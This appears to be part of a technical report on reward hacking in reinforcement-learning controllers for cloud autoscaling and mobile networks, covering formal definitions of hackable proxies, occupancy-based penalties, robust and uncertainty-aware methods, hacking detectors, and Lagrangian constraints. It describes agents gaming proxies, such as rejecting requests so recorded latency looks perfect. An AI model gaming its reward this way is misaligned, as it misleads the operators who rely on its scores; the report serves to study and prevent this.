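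Published cases from narrow controllers are hard to find. The clearest involves the job scheduler Decima, which in simulation put off large jobs until the training episode ended. A later section covers cases from language-model agents. The infrastructure examples below are hypothetical unless the text names a source.

### Where the gap comes from

Sometimes the reward formula lacks a term for something operators want. *Performance-Aware Management of Cloud Resources* (2018), a survey, describes the reward of a learning autoscaler as the quality of service that the application achieves, such as its response time or throughput. It names no term for cost or for other tenants. The survey reports no failure from this, but such a reward would lead the invented autoscaler to overspend. At 800 requests a second, every setting from ten to 20 replicas would score the same because no request would be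 late. Load sometimes jumps, and 20 replicas absorb more jumps than ten, so a well-trained agent would run 20 all day, at twice the cost. Adding a cost term would correct the overspending, but the reward would still not account for harm to neighbouring jobs.

The agent may also be able to influence the measurement. Suppose the invented service rejects requests whenever its short queue is full, and the monitoring software records latency only for requests that receive an answer. With one replica, the service answers 100 requests a second on time and rejects the other 700, so the recorded share of late requests is zero. Under the weights from the previous section, the penalty per step falls from 0.0450 with ten replicas to 0.0045 with one, so the agent earns its best score by rejecting seven requests in eight. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a toy problem with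 the same fault, in which a robot should water tomatoes but also scores points for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

A third fault is harder to see in advance, because the proxy works well until the agent starts to optimise it. Under a conventional scaling rule, replicas seldom restart, so high processor utilisation means that the service is answering many requests, and an engineer might reasonably reward it. But replicas also use processor time while they warm up, so an agent can raise utilisation without answering any more requests if it keeps removing replicas and starting new ones. The link between utilisation and useful work held only under the old rule. Laidlaw and colleagues give a tested example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes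 when people drive normally, but the trained cars raised it by blocking the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps stopped completely.

Finally, the formula may contain the right quantities with the wrong weights, as when the hypothetical autoscaler dropped its tenth replica. This fault is the easiest to find, because anyone can calculate from the formula how much of one quantity offsets a given amount of another. That calculation doesn't reveal a missing term, and a correlation that will break later still looks normal in the logs.

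### When a proxy cannot be hacked

How close must a proxy be to the true reward before optimising it is safe? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal treatment. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

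$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair if switching from one policy to another never raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. The proxy may still give equal scores to policies that the true reward scores differently.

A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if all of them earn the same return, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank the policies identically. The main theorem is that on any set of policies containing an open set, two reward functions that are both non-trivial and unhackable must be equivalent. Roughly, an open set contains, along with each of its policies, every policy that results from slightly changing that policy's action probabilities. The set of all stationary policies, those that depend only on the current state, contains an open set. So if neither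 the proxy nor the true reward is trivial on that set, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

Three policies for the invented autoscaler illustrate the reason. The proxy scores 1 for a day on which the service meets its SLO and 0 for any other day. The true reward also registers how bad a failure is:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
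| Ten replicas every day | 1 | 1 |
| Nine replicas every day | 0.8 | 0 |
| One replica every day | 0 | 0 |

With only these three policies, the pair is unhackable. The proxy gives nine replicas the same reward as one, which loses information, but it reverses no ranking. Adding a fourth policy makes the pair hackable. This policy tosses a fair coin each morning and runs ten replicas on heads and one on tails, so its expected true and proxy rewards are both 0.5. Replacing nine replicas with the coin toss raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 0.8 to 0.5. The same reversal occurs with any coin whose probability of heads is above 0 and below 80%. With the fair coin, an operator who tracks "days within SLO" would record an improvement even though the service was almost entirely down on about half the days.

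The general argument has the same structure. The return of a policy is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. If a small change of policy alters these counts by a vector $d$, the two returns change by $R_1 \cdot d$ and $R_2 \cdot d$. Unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same directions, some $d$ makes one product positive and the other negative. In an open set, the agent can move a little way in every feasible direction, including that one.

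The daily coin toss isn't a stationary policy, because the agent must remember the result until the evening. Skalse and colleagues extend the argument to stationary policies by proving that small changes in their action probabilities can shift the visit counts in every feasible direction. The argument still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, are considered, because both sets contain a region with volume.

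Skalse and colleagues' result holds only under a condition on the set of policies. Laidlaw and colleagues omit this condition when they summarise the result as a proof that an unhackable proxy must be a rescaled copy of the true reward. The condition matters in practice, because Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

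One example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, which gives it eight possible plans. If every room is worth 1 and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never reverses the true ranking of two plans. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, so the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair. A proxy that counts every room but gets their values wrong can also be safe or hackable. Valuing every room at 1 is safe when the true values are 1, 1.5 and, for the kitchen, 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more than both combined.

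For an autoscaler, the theorem about finite sets of policies is useful only if the set is small. A table-based agent with 20 replica counts, ten bands of load and three actions has 200 states and $3^{200}$ deterministic policies, roughly $10^{95}$. The theorem guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists for this set, but it does not show that the engineer's proxy is one. If the agent may only choose among five utilisation targets for a conventional scaling rule, operators can rank the targets by hand, because there are only ten pairs to compare. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that engineers must prevent hacking by limiting the available policies or how hard the agent optimises.

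The paper acknowledges that its definition is very strict. It treats a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one, and it counts reversals that no training run would ever reach, so a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked in practice. The paper also cites experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for several environments and observed hacking in five of nine settings.

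### Measuring against a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how engineers choose proxies. An engineer pictures a system running normally and picks a measure that tracks success under those conditions. The base policy $\pi_0$ represents this normal behaviour, and might be the scaling rule already in use. A proxy $\tilde R$ is $r$-correlated with the true reward $R$ if their correlation is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. Unlike the definition by Skalse and colleagues, this one includes a threshold, so a mediocre result does not count as hacking unless it is worse than that of the existing rule.

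The next step is a bound on how far the true reward can fall. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, which researchers call its occupancy measure. The chi-squared divergence measures how far a new policy's occupancy departs from that of the base policy:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1$$

It is zero when the two are identical and becomes very large when the new policy spends much of its time where the base policy seldom goes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

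$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The left side is the gain in true reward, which nobody can measure. The right side is the gain in proxy reward minus a charge for leaving familiar territory, and the charge shrinks as the correlation approaches 1.

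This example uses the invented autoscaler with a steady load of 800 requests a second and a cautious trusted rule. The table measures rewards relative to ten replicas, in units of the 0.0045 penalty for one replica, and ignores churn. Under the proxy, nine replicas score 0.2 higher than ten, as in the previous section. The true values assume that operators consider running nine replicas, which breaks the SLO, as bad as paying for four replicas they don't need.

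| Replicas | Share of time under the trusted rule | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | 1% | 0.2 | −4 |
| Ten | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Eleven | 50% | −1 | −1 |

Over the trusted rule's own behaviour, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.73, so the proxy looks decent. A policy that always runs ten replicas raises the proxy reward by 0.99 standard deviations, with $\chi^2 = 1/0.49 - 1 = 1.04$. The penalty is $\sqrt{(1-0.73^2) \times 1.04} \approx 0.70$, so the true reward must rise by at least $(0.99-0.70)/0.73 \approx 0.40$ standard deviations. For a policy that always runs nine, $\chi^2 = 1/0.01 - 1 = 99$, and the penalty is 6.8.

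| New policy | Gain in proxy reward | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten replicas | 0.99 | at least 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Always nine replicas | 1.39 | at least −7.4 | −5.7 |

An agent that optimises the proxy alone chooses nine replicas. An agent that maximises the right side of the bound chooses ten over nine. That is the training method Laidlaw and colleagues propose, with the objective

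$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Developers of language models already penalize departures from a base model, but they compare the probabilities of individual actions, which can miss slow drift. Suppose the trusted rule never removes the tenth replica and a learned policy removes it with a probability of 1% each minute. The two policies look almost the same at any given decision. But if the learned policy also never restores the replica, the service drops to nine replicas after an average of 100 minutes and stays there. This drift changes the occupancy measure much more than the action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum change in true reward.

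In large problems nobody can compute the occupancy ratio directly, so the ORPO algorithm trains a second neural network to distinguish the learned policy's samples from the base policy's. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the ratio is high. It updates the policy and the network in turn.

The experiments covered five problems, with five random seeds each. Four of them have hand-written proxies. The traffic task rewards speed, the pandemic task sets lockdown levels under a proxy that omits political cost, the glucose task doses insulin under a proxy that favours low spending, and the gridworld is the tomato problem. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better, with the best penalty strength for each method:

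| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training on the proxy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with a standard penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with the chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
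| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy alone did far worse than the base policy on all four tasks, so each task meets the definition of reward hacking. In a fifth problem, a language model was trained on a small reward model while a larger one supplied the true reward. The true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty.

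The occupancy penalty closed roughly 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about 11% in the pandemic task. This is probably because the pandemic proxy lacks a term, and staying near a trusted policy prevents disasters but doesn't supply the missing term. If that is right, the method would work better on a cluster when the utilisation reward stops matching operators' goals under optimisation than when the reward leaves out the effect on other users' jobs.

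### Would the bound hold on a cluster?

None of these experiments involved computing infrastructure, though a cluster has some advantages. The scaling rule already in production is a trusted policy, and it produces plenty of logs. With 200 states and three actions, an engineer could estimate the occupancy ratio by counting how often each of the 600 state-action combinations occurs. A month of one-minute decisions gives 43,200 log entries.

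When a rule avoids harmful settings, its logs contain no evidence about how the proxy behaves there. Suppose the trusted rule in the worked example had never run nine replicas. The proxy and the true reward agree perfectly on ten and eleven, so the measured correlation would be 1, and the formula for $\lambda$ would set the penalty to zero. The theorem would still be correct, because it covers only policies that stay where the base policy has been. But an engineer who switched off the penalty based on those logs would have no protection at nine replicas, the one setting where the proxy fails.

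Changes in demand are a separate problem. The occupancy measure covers states, and an autoscaler's state includes the request rate, which the agent does not control. During a surge larger than any in the logs, every policy, including the trusted rule, reaches states that the logs don't contain, so a penalty based on those logs would punish the learned agent for the surge itself. The penalty needs to compare the agent with what the trusted rule would have done under the same load, which usually requires a simulator.

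$r$ also depends on the true reward, which nobody has. Operators could estimate that reward by rating a sample of past hours, using incident reports and tenant complaints. But a small sample would contain few bad hours, and those hours strongly affect $r$. In the worked example, the 1% of time at nine replicas lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.73.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, drop the idea of trusting a single proxy. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

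$$\max_\pi \; \min_{R \,\in\, \mathcal{R}_{\text{corr}}} J(\pi,R)$$

The inner problem looks hopeless, since the set $\mathcal{R}_{\text{corr}}$ is infinite, but it has an exact solution. Let $g$ be the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations. The worst-case change in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

The useful change is the subtraction of $g^2$, which removes from the penalty the part of any departure from the trusted policy that raises the proxy. In the worked example, the guarantee for always running ten replicas improves from 0.40 to 0.56. For always running nine, the guarantee is −5.7, which equals the actual loss because the invented true reward happens to be the worst one consistent with that correlation. The method is also more cautious than ORPO when the proxy is poor. With the proxy scaled to unit variance and $r =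 0.3$, the ratio of penalty weight to reward weight is 3.2, compared with 0.95 in ORPO.

An adversary who can choose any reward can choose absurd ones, so Liu and colleagues add a version in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. The adversary chooses only the weights. This version suits infrastructure, where most rewards are already weighted sums of lateness, cost and churn. Engineers can also use the worst-case weights to identify the feature on which the learned policy is most vulnerable.

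On the same five kinds of task, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than ORPO, with comparable true returns. The worst-case comparison favours their method because the method optimises worst-case return. A more telling test sampled 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlation levels on the traffic and pandemic tasks. The general version had the highest average and the lowest variance across a wide range of levels. The version with known features did worse when the evaluation used features missing from its training. An autoscaler trained on lateness, cost and churn would have the same gap in its training if the operators also cared about evictions.

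The correlation still places no limit on the adversary in states the reference policy never visits, and the worst case is unbounded. Liu and colleagues leave trajectories that enter these states out of the worst-case scores and report separately how much time each policy spends in them. They found that ORPO visited some of these states, partly because its developers had not trained the second network for long enough, and that longer training cut those visits considerably. They also state that no principled method exists for choosing $r$. They searched for values and settled on a range from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, which is too wide for an operator to guess the right value.

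### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

The methods so far judge an action by how often a trusted policy took it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, judges it by how much several estimates disagree. The agent keeps a group of value estimators that start from different random settings, and it also receives ratings from several annotators. It scores each action by

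$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the spread among the estimators, $\sigma_h$ is the spread among the annotators, and the other symbols are weights. Suppose nine replicas have an estimated value of 11 with spreads of 0.2 and 0.4, and ten have a value of 10 with both spreads at 0.05. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, nine replicas score $11/1.6 = 6.9$ and ten score $10/1.1 = 9.1$. The agent stays at ten.

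In most of the controllers in this report, this formula would favor uncertain options instead of penalizing them. DeepRM, Decima and the invented autoscaler all use penalties, so their values are negative, and dividing a negative number by 1.6 brings it closer to zero. If nine replicas had a value of −10 and ten had −11, the same spreads would give −6.3 for nine and −10 for ten, making nine, the uncertain option, look much better. Singha's proofs assume positive values. Adding a constant to every reward would satisfy that assumption, but the size of the constant would then determine how strongly uncertainty counts.

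In gridworlds with trap squares that give points but harm the true goal, the method cut visits to traps by 93.6% on the largest grid, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. Measuring uncertainty without acting on it helped little. On the smallest grid, an agent that measured both kinds of spread but applied no discounting still hit the trap 13.5 times per episode, compared with 16.2 for ordinary learning and about zero for the full method. But the safer agent also earned little observed reward, averaging 1.23 per episode on the largest grid. The goal alone is worth ten points, so the agent probably seldom reached it.

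The results depend on the assumption that the proxy is most wrong where the estimates disagree most. This holds by design in Singha's experiments, where one of the simulated annotators gives erratic ratings at the traps, so disagreement marks the squares the agent should avoid. A cluster has no such built-in signal. If the reward has no term for evictions, every estimator learns from the same incomplete reward, and with enough data they will all predict no penalty for evicting a neighbour. Human ratings could supply the missing disagreement, but only if the raters know about the evictions.

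### Stress-testing the score

Another approach is to test the evaluator (the reward formula and the measurements it uses) without changing the agent's training. An engineer makes a change that should clearly lower the score and checks that it does. For the invented service, this could mean rejecting half of all requests in a test environment. If the recorded share of late requests stays at zero, the engineer has found a flaw in the evaluator before any agent exploits it. The test doesn't require a true reward, only a case where the right answer is obvious, but it can't reveal faults that nobody thought to test for.

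Automated monitoring can widen the search for reward hacking. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors and ran them on 15,247 training episodes from Atari games, simulated robots, gridworlds and custom problems. One detector raises an alarm when the correlation between proxy and true reward drops by more than 0.5 within 50 steps. Another learns which sequences of three actions are normal and flags episodes that depart from them. A third flags unusual reward statistics, such as sudden jumps. On the 2,156 episodes that three experts labelled, the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

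The correlation detector needs the true reward at every step, which the researchers could define for a game but a cluster operator doesn't have. The detectors for action sequences and reward statistics need only logs, so they could already run on a cluster. If an autoscaler started repeatedly removing and adding replicas to raise utilisation, the sequence detector would have a fair chance of flagging the unusual pattern. It would also flag a good new policy, which is a problem because a learned controller has little value unless it sometimes acts differently from the old rule.

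False alarms would probably be more common in operation than the headline figure suggests, because hacking may be much rarer there than in the labelled sample. If a fifth of the labelled episodes involved hacking, the reported figures imply that the detectors wrongly flag 5.6% of clean episodes. At that rate, only about one alarm in eight would be real if 1% of a live controller's episodes involved hacking. Shihab and colleagues also tested countermeasures, which reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled scenarios but lowered performance by 9.1%. They expect worse results in practice, partly because normal behaviour drifts over time. On a shared cluster, the tenants change what counts as normal every day.

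## Writing limits into the learning problem

With a weighted reward, the hypothetical autoscaler violated its SLO to save a replica. An engineer can instead remove late requests from the reward and limit them separately. The agent then uses as few replicas as the limit allows.

### A condition or a price

Khilji and colleagues argue that an SLO is an "operational invariant", a condition the system must always meet. They say better measurement can't fix a weighted reward because the formula itself is wrong. They want engineers to take hard limits directly from service contracts. Recent practice is mixed, and the reward in *Learning to Remember* (March 2026) still treats SLO compliance as one of four weighted terms, with a weight of 0.55.

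One reply is that every limit implies a weight on harm, whether or not anyone states it. The invented SLO tolerates 0.1% of requests being late because somebody decided that reducing that share further wasn't worth the money. The mathematics supports this reply, because solving a problem with a limit produces a number, the multiplier, that works as a weight on harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

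At any one load, a limit and a well-chosen weight can lead to the same policy, but the weight needed changes with the load. At 800 requests a second, the invented service keeps its tenth replica only if the weight is at least 12.5, as worked out below. At the load where ten replicas left 0.05% of requests late and nine left 0.14%, the weight would have to be about 56. Operators who set a weight therefore need to know the highest value required at any load, while those who set a limit need only the 0.1% they have already promised.

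### What the limit guarantees

A constrained Markov decision process adds a measure of harm $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ to the ordinary learning problem. (The research literature calls this harm "cost", which here would be easy to confuse with money.) If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected harm, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

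When there are several limits, each has its own measure and its own $d$. For the invented autoscaler, the reward is minus the number of replicas divided by 20, the harm is the share of late requests, and $d$ is 0.001.

Textbook definitions discount future harm in the same way as future reward, which doesn't match an SLO. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one decision a minute, half of the weight falls on the first 69 minutes, so late requests in the evening would hardly count towards a limit measured from midnight. The example below therefore uses a plain average instead.

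Limits also differ in how often they must hold. Suppose a policy runs nine replicas every fourth day, with 0.4% of requests late, and ten on the other days, with none late:

| The limit holds | Condition on the late share | Does this policy meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| on average | the long-run mean is at most 0.1% | yes, exactly |
| with high probability | at least 99% of days are within 0.1% | no, only 75% are |
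| at every step | every minute is within 0.1% | no |

The standard constrained problem gives only the guarantee in the top row. Khilji and colleagues recommend constrained Markov decision processes for imposing hard constraints, but a limit on an average is much weaker than the invariant they describe.

Some limits can realistically be guaranteed at every step. For example, whether bandwidth shares exceed a link's capacity depends only on the action, so software can check their sum before carrying out the action. Latency can't be guaranteed this way because it also depends on traffic. No training method can keep the hypothetical service within its SLO at 2,500 requests a second.

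### From a limit to a multiplier

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to turn it into a series of ordinary ones. It begins with the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push $L$ down without end by raising $\lambda$. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_R(\pi)$. The policy with the highest worst-case $L$ is therefore the best one that respects the limit.

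Training reverses the order. It holds $\lambda$ fixed while the agent looks for the best policy, and then adjusts $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ fixed, the agent has an ordinary problem with the reward $r - \lambda c$, which any standard algorithm can handle. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that reversing the order doesn't change the answer for constrained Markov decision processes, though this may require policies that choose between actions at random.

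The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - d)$, so a small step downhill gives the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls while harm is below it.

### The autoscaler under a limit

Suppose the load stays at 800 requests a second and the operators let the agent choose only between nine and ten replicas. In each round, the agent finds and runs the best choice for the current multiplier $\lambda$, and the training program then updates $\lambda$ with a step size of 500. The agent minimises the penalty $n/20 + \lambda v$, where $n$ is the number of replicas and $v$ is the share of late requests. The penalty is $0.45 + 0.004\lambda$ for nine replicas and 0.50 for ten, so ten replicas have the lower penalty only when $\lambda$ exceeds $0.05/0.004 = 12.5$.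 The earlier weights of 0.90 on late requests and 0.09 on replicas amounted to a fixed multiplier of 10, which is too low for the agent to keep the tenth replica.

A round at nine replicas raises the multiplier by $500 \times 0.003 = 1.5$, and a round at ten lowers it by $500 \times 0.001 = 0.5$. Starting from zero, with ties going to the cheaper option:

| Round | Multiplier | Replicas | Late requests |
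|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.4% |
| 3 to 8 | 3.0 to 10.5 | 9 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 12.0 | 9 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 13.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 13.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12.5 | 9 | 0.4% |
| 13 | 14.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 14 | 13.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 13.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 16 | 12.5 | 9 | 0.4% |

The agent exceeds the SLO's rate for nine rounds because the multiplier starts too low and only violations can raise it. If the agent learns on the live service, users experience those violations, and later rounds never make up for them. The multiplier is 500 times the total excess so far, so while it stays near 13, the total excess stays at about 26 rounds' allowance. If each round is a day, that is 1.8 million late requests. Training in a simulator first and starting the live service with a multiplier of 13.5 would avoid most of them, provided that the simulator's estimate of the multiplier is about right.

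From round 12 the agent exceeds the limit in one round out of four, which brings the average to exactly 0.1%. The algorithm is working correctly, because the limit applies to the average and mixing nine and ten replicas in this proportion costs 0.4875 per step instead of 0.50. Operators who need every day to be within 0.1% have to write a different limit.

With a step size of 5,000, one round at nine replicas would raise the multiplier to 15, and the initial run of violations would last one round instead of nine. This works only because the invented agent finds its new best policy immediately. Neural-network policies take many updates to respond, and the convergence theory that Spoor and colleagues describe requires the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy.

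### Why the multiplier swings in training

When the policy responds slowly, the multiplier keeps rising until harm has fallen to the limit, by which point the multiplier is too high. The policy becomes too cautious, the multiplier slowly falls, and harm drifts back over the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) builds on an older analysis in which the policy's parameters follow the same kind of equation as a weight on a spring with friction.

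Their remedy comes from control engineering. The ordinary update depends only on the accumulated excess. A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) also uses the present excess and its recent change:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ K_P\,\xi_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\bigr)$$

Here $\xi_k$ is the current excess over the limit, $I_k$ the accumulated excess, $\partial_k$ the latest change in harm, and the three $K$s are settings. The multiplier can then rise as soon as harm jumps, before the excess accumulates. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) report that a version without the derivative term reliably steadied the multiplier, while momentum, a standard way to smooth training, did not.

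Later results are less encouraging. Spoor and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight tasks, each at two different limits, with ten runs per combination. By a count of their published averages, the ordinary update kept harm within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations and the PID version in nine. On one navigation task with a limit of 10, harm under the PID version averaged 27.5. They tried only one group of PID settings, so better tuning might reverse this, but an operator would have to do that tuning. *LOCU* (2026) found that with several interacting limits, only a narrow range of settings kept harm reasonably steady near the limits. A cluster usually has several limits, at least one for each tenant. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation,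 so far only in simulation.

An average can also hide runs that broke the limit, which matters because an operator usually deploys the result of one run. On one of Spoor and colleagues' running tasks, with a limit of 25, the ordinary update averaged 22.3 across ten runs. The standard deviation was 15.1, so some of those runs very probably broke the limit.

### SafeSlicing: limits on a small mobile network

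Network slicing divides a mobile network into virtual networks, each with promised performance for a tenant. *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) presents SafeSlicing, a controller that divides radio capacity, link bandwidth and graphics-processor time among three slices every 15 minutes. The reward is the negative of the total allocation. Latency in each slice must average at most 0.6 seconds, and the slices together may never take more than 80% of any resource, because the rest belongs to other users.

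Each slice's latency limit has a multiplier. For the capacity limit, the researchers attached a second neural network to the policy and trained it beforehand to turn any proposed allocation into one that fits, while keeping its outputs about as varied as its inputs. Cutting oversized proposals back to 80% would also make them fit, but it would turn many different proposals into the same allocation, and the agent would learn nothing from trying them.

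The testbed had three phones, one base station, a network switch and an edge server, which used one graphics card to analyse video frames from the phones. The agent trained for 200 episodes in a simulator and 100 on the testbed. The simulator could not replace the real system, because under the same policy about 90% of latencies were below 0.73 seconds in simulation but only 62% were on the testbed.

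Liu, Choi and Han compared SafeSlicing with a reward that used fixed weights and with RCPO, a Lagrangian method without the capacity network. After training on the testbed, the results were:

| | SafeSlicing | RCPO | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average resource use | 34.3% | 42.8% | 47.1% |
| Average latency (seconds) | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.25 | 0.71 ± 0.16 |
| Violations of the capacity limit | 0.0% | 12.7% | 12.4% |

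RCPO also adjusts multipliers, but it missed the latency limit by about as much as the fixed weights did. The study is therefore better evidence for building the capacity limit into the policy than for using multipliers. SafeSlicing's latency was right at the limit, with a spread of 0.03 seconds, so some readings were above it. The researchers count a 5% deviation as acceptable. An agent that saves resources under a limit on an average will tend to end up at that limit, as the hypothetical autoscaler did.

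### Orange's core-network autoscaler

The core of a mobile network registers phones and sets up their sessions, and it can crash when too many phones connect at once. In *Safe RL for Core Network autoscaling* (2024), Long and Fraysse of the telecoms company Orange trained agents to choose how many virtual machines run the core. The reward favoured memory use near 70% and penalised dropped sessions. Harm started to count when the connection rate passed a threshold, and a crash counted as 10. The limit on harm was 2 for each batch of 640 steps, so a single crash equalled the limit for five batches.

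One study compared PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that keeps each policy update small, with four versions that handle the limit separately, using a simulator with up to 100 machines and a month of recorded call traffic. Plain PPO had a penalty for crashes in its reward and still caused the most crashes and dropped sessions. The PID version caused the fewest but used 60 machines on average, compared with 45 for the ordinary Lagrangian version. The paper shows one curve per algorithm and no spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

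They then ran the ordinary Lagrangian version on Magma, an open-source core network, with up to five machines. The 3,000 steps took 134 hours and included six crashes, about one every 22 hours. Dropped sessions averaged 0.001 per step, compared with 0.07 and 0.079 for two earlier agents without limits, and the agent also used fewer machines. However, the earlier results came from an older Magma release and different learning algorithms, and nobody ran plain PPO on the platform, so it is unclear how much the limit contributed. The crashes show that a Lagrangian agent can harm a real system while it learns.

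### Results under changed conditions

Both studies tested their agents under much the same limits and types of traffic as in training. In *SafeSlice*, Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025) varied both in a simulated network that served video, voice and virtual-reality games. They trained agents with a 10-millisecond latency limit for the games, then tested them on familiar or changed traffic with a limit of 10 or 5 milliseconds.

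A Lagrangian agent kept violations low only when conditions resembled those in training. This is expected because training fits the policy to one limit and one mix of traffic, and the policy adapts to a new limit only through more rounds of violations and updates. An agent with the latency requirement in its reward broke the long-run limit in every group of tests.

Nagib and colleagues' own system had up to 93% fewer violations than the alternatives. It predicts the latency of each proposed allocation and replaces those that look unsafe, an approach the next section covers. Their system and the Lagrangian agent used different learning algorithms, which may explain part of the gap, but the result still weakens the case for relying on a multiplier alone when conditions change. Researchers continue to build on constrained formulations, as *SliceFed* (2026) does to divide radio spectrum among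 slices.

### Estimating harm in advance

Many Lagrangian agents learn to estimate both future reward and future harm for each state. Researchers call the harm estimator a cost critic. Suppose an autoscaler removes a replica at 8:57, just before a rush at 9:00, and a replacement takes five minutes to start. No request is late in the next minute, so an immediate measurement shows no harm. A cost critic trained on earlier mornings can predict the late requests at 9:00 and include them in its estimate of the harm from the removal.

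Estimating reward and cost separately also helps when the multiplier changes. When $\lambda$ moves from 12.0 to 13.5, the agent only has to combine the same two estimates with the new weight. A single estimate of $r - \lambda c$ would be out of date after every update to $\lambda$.

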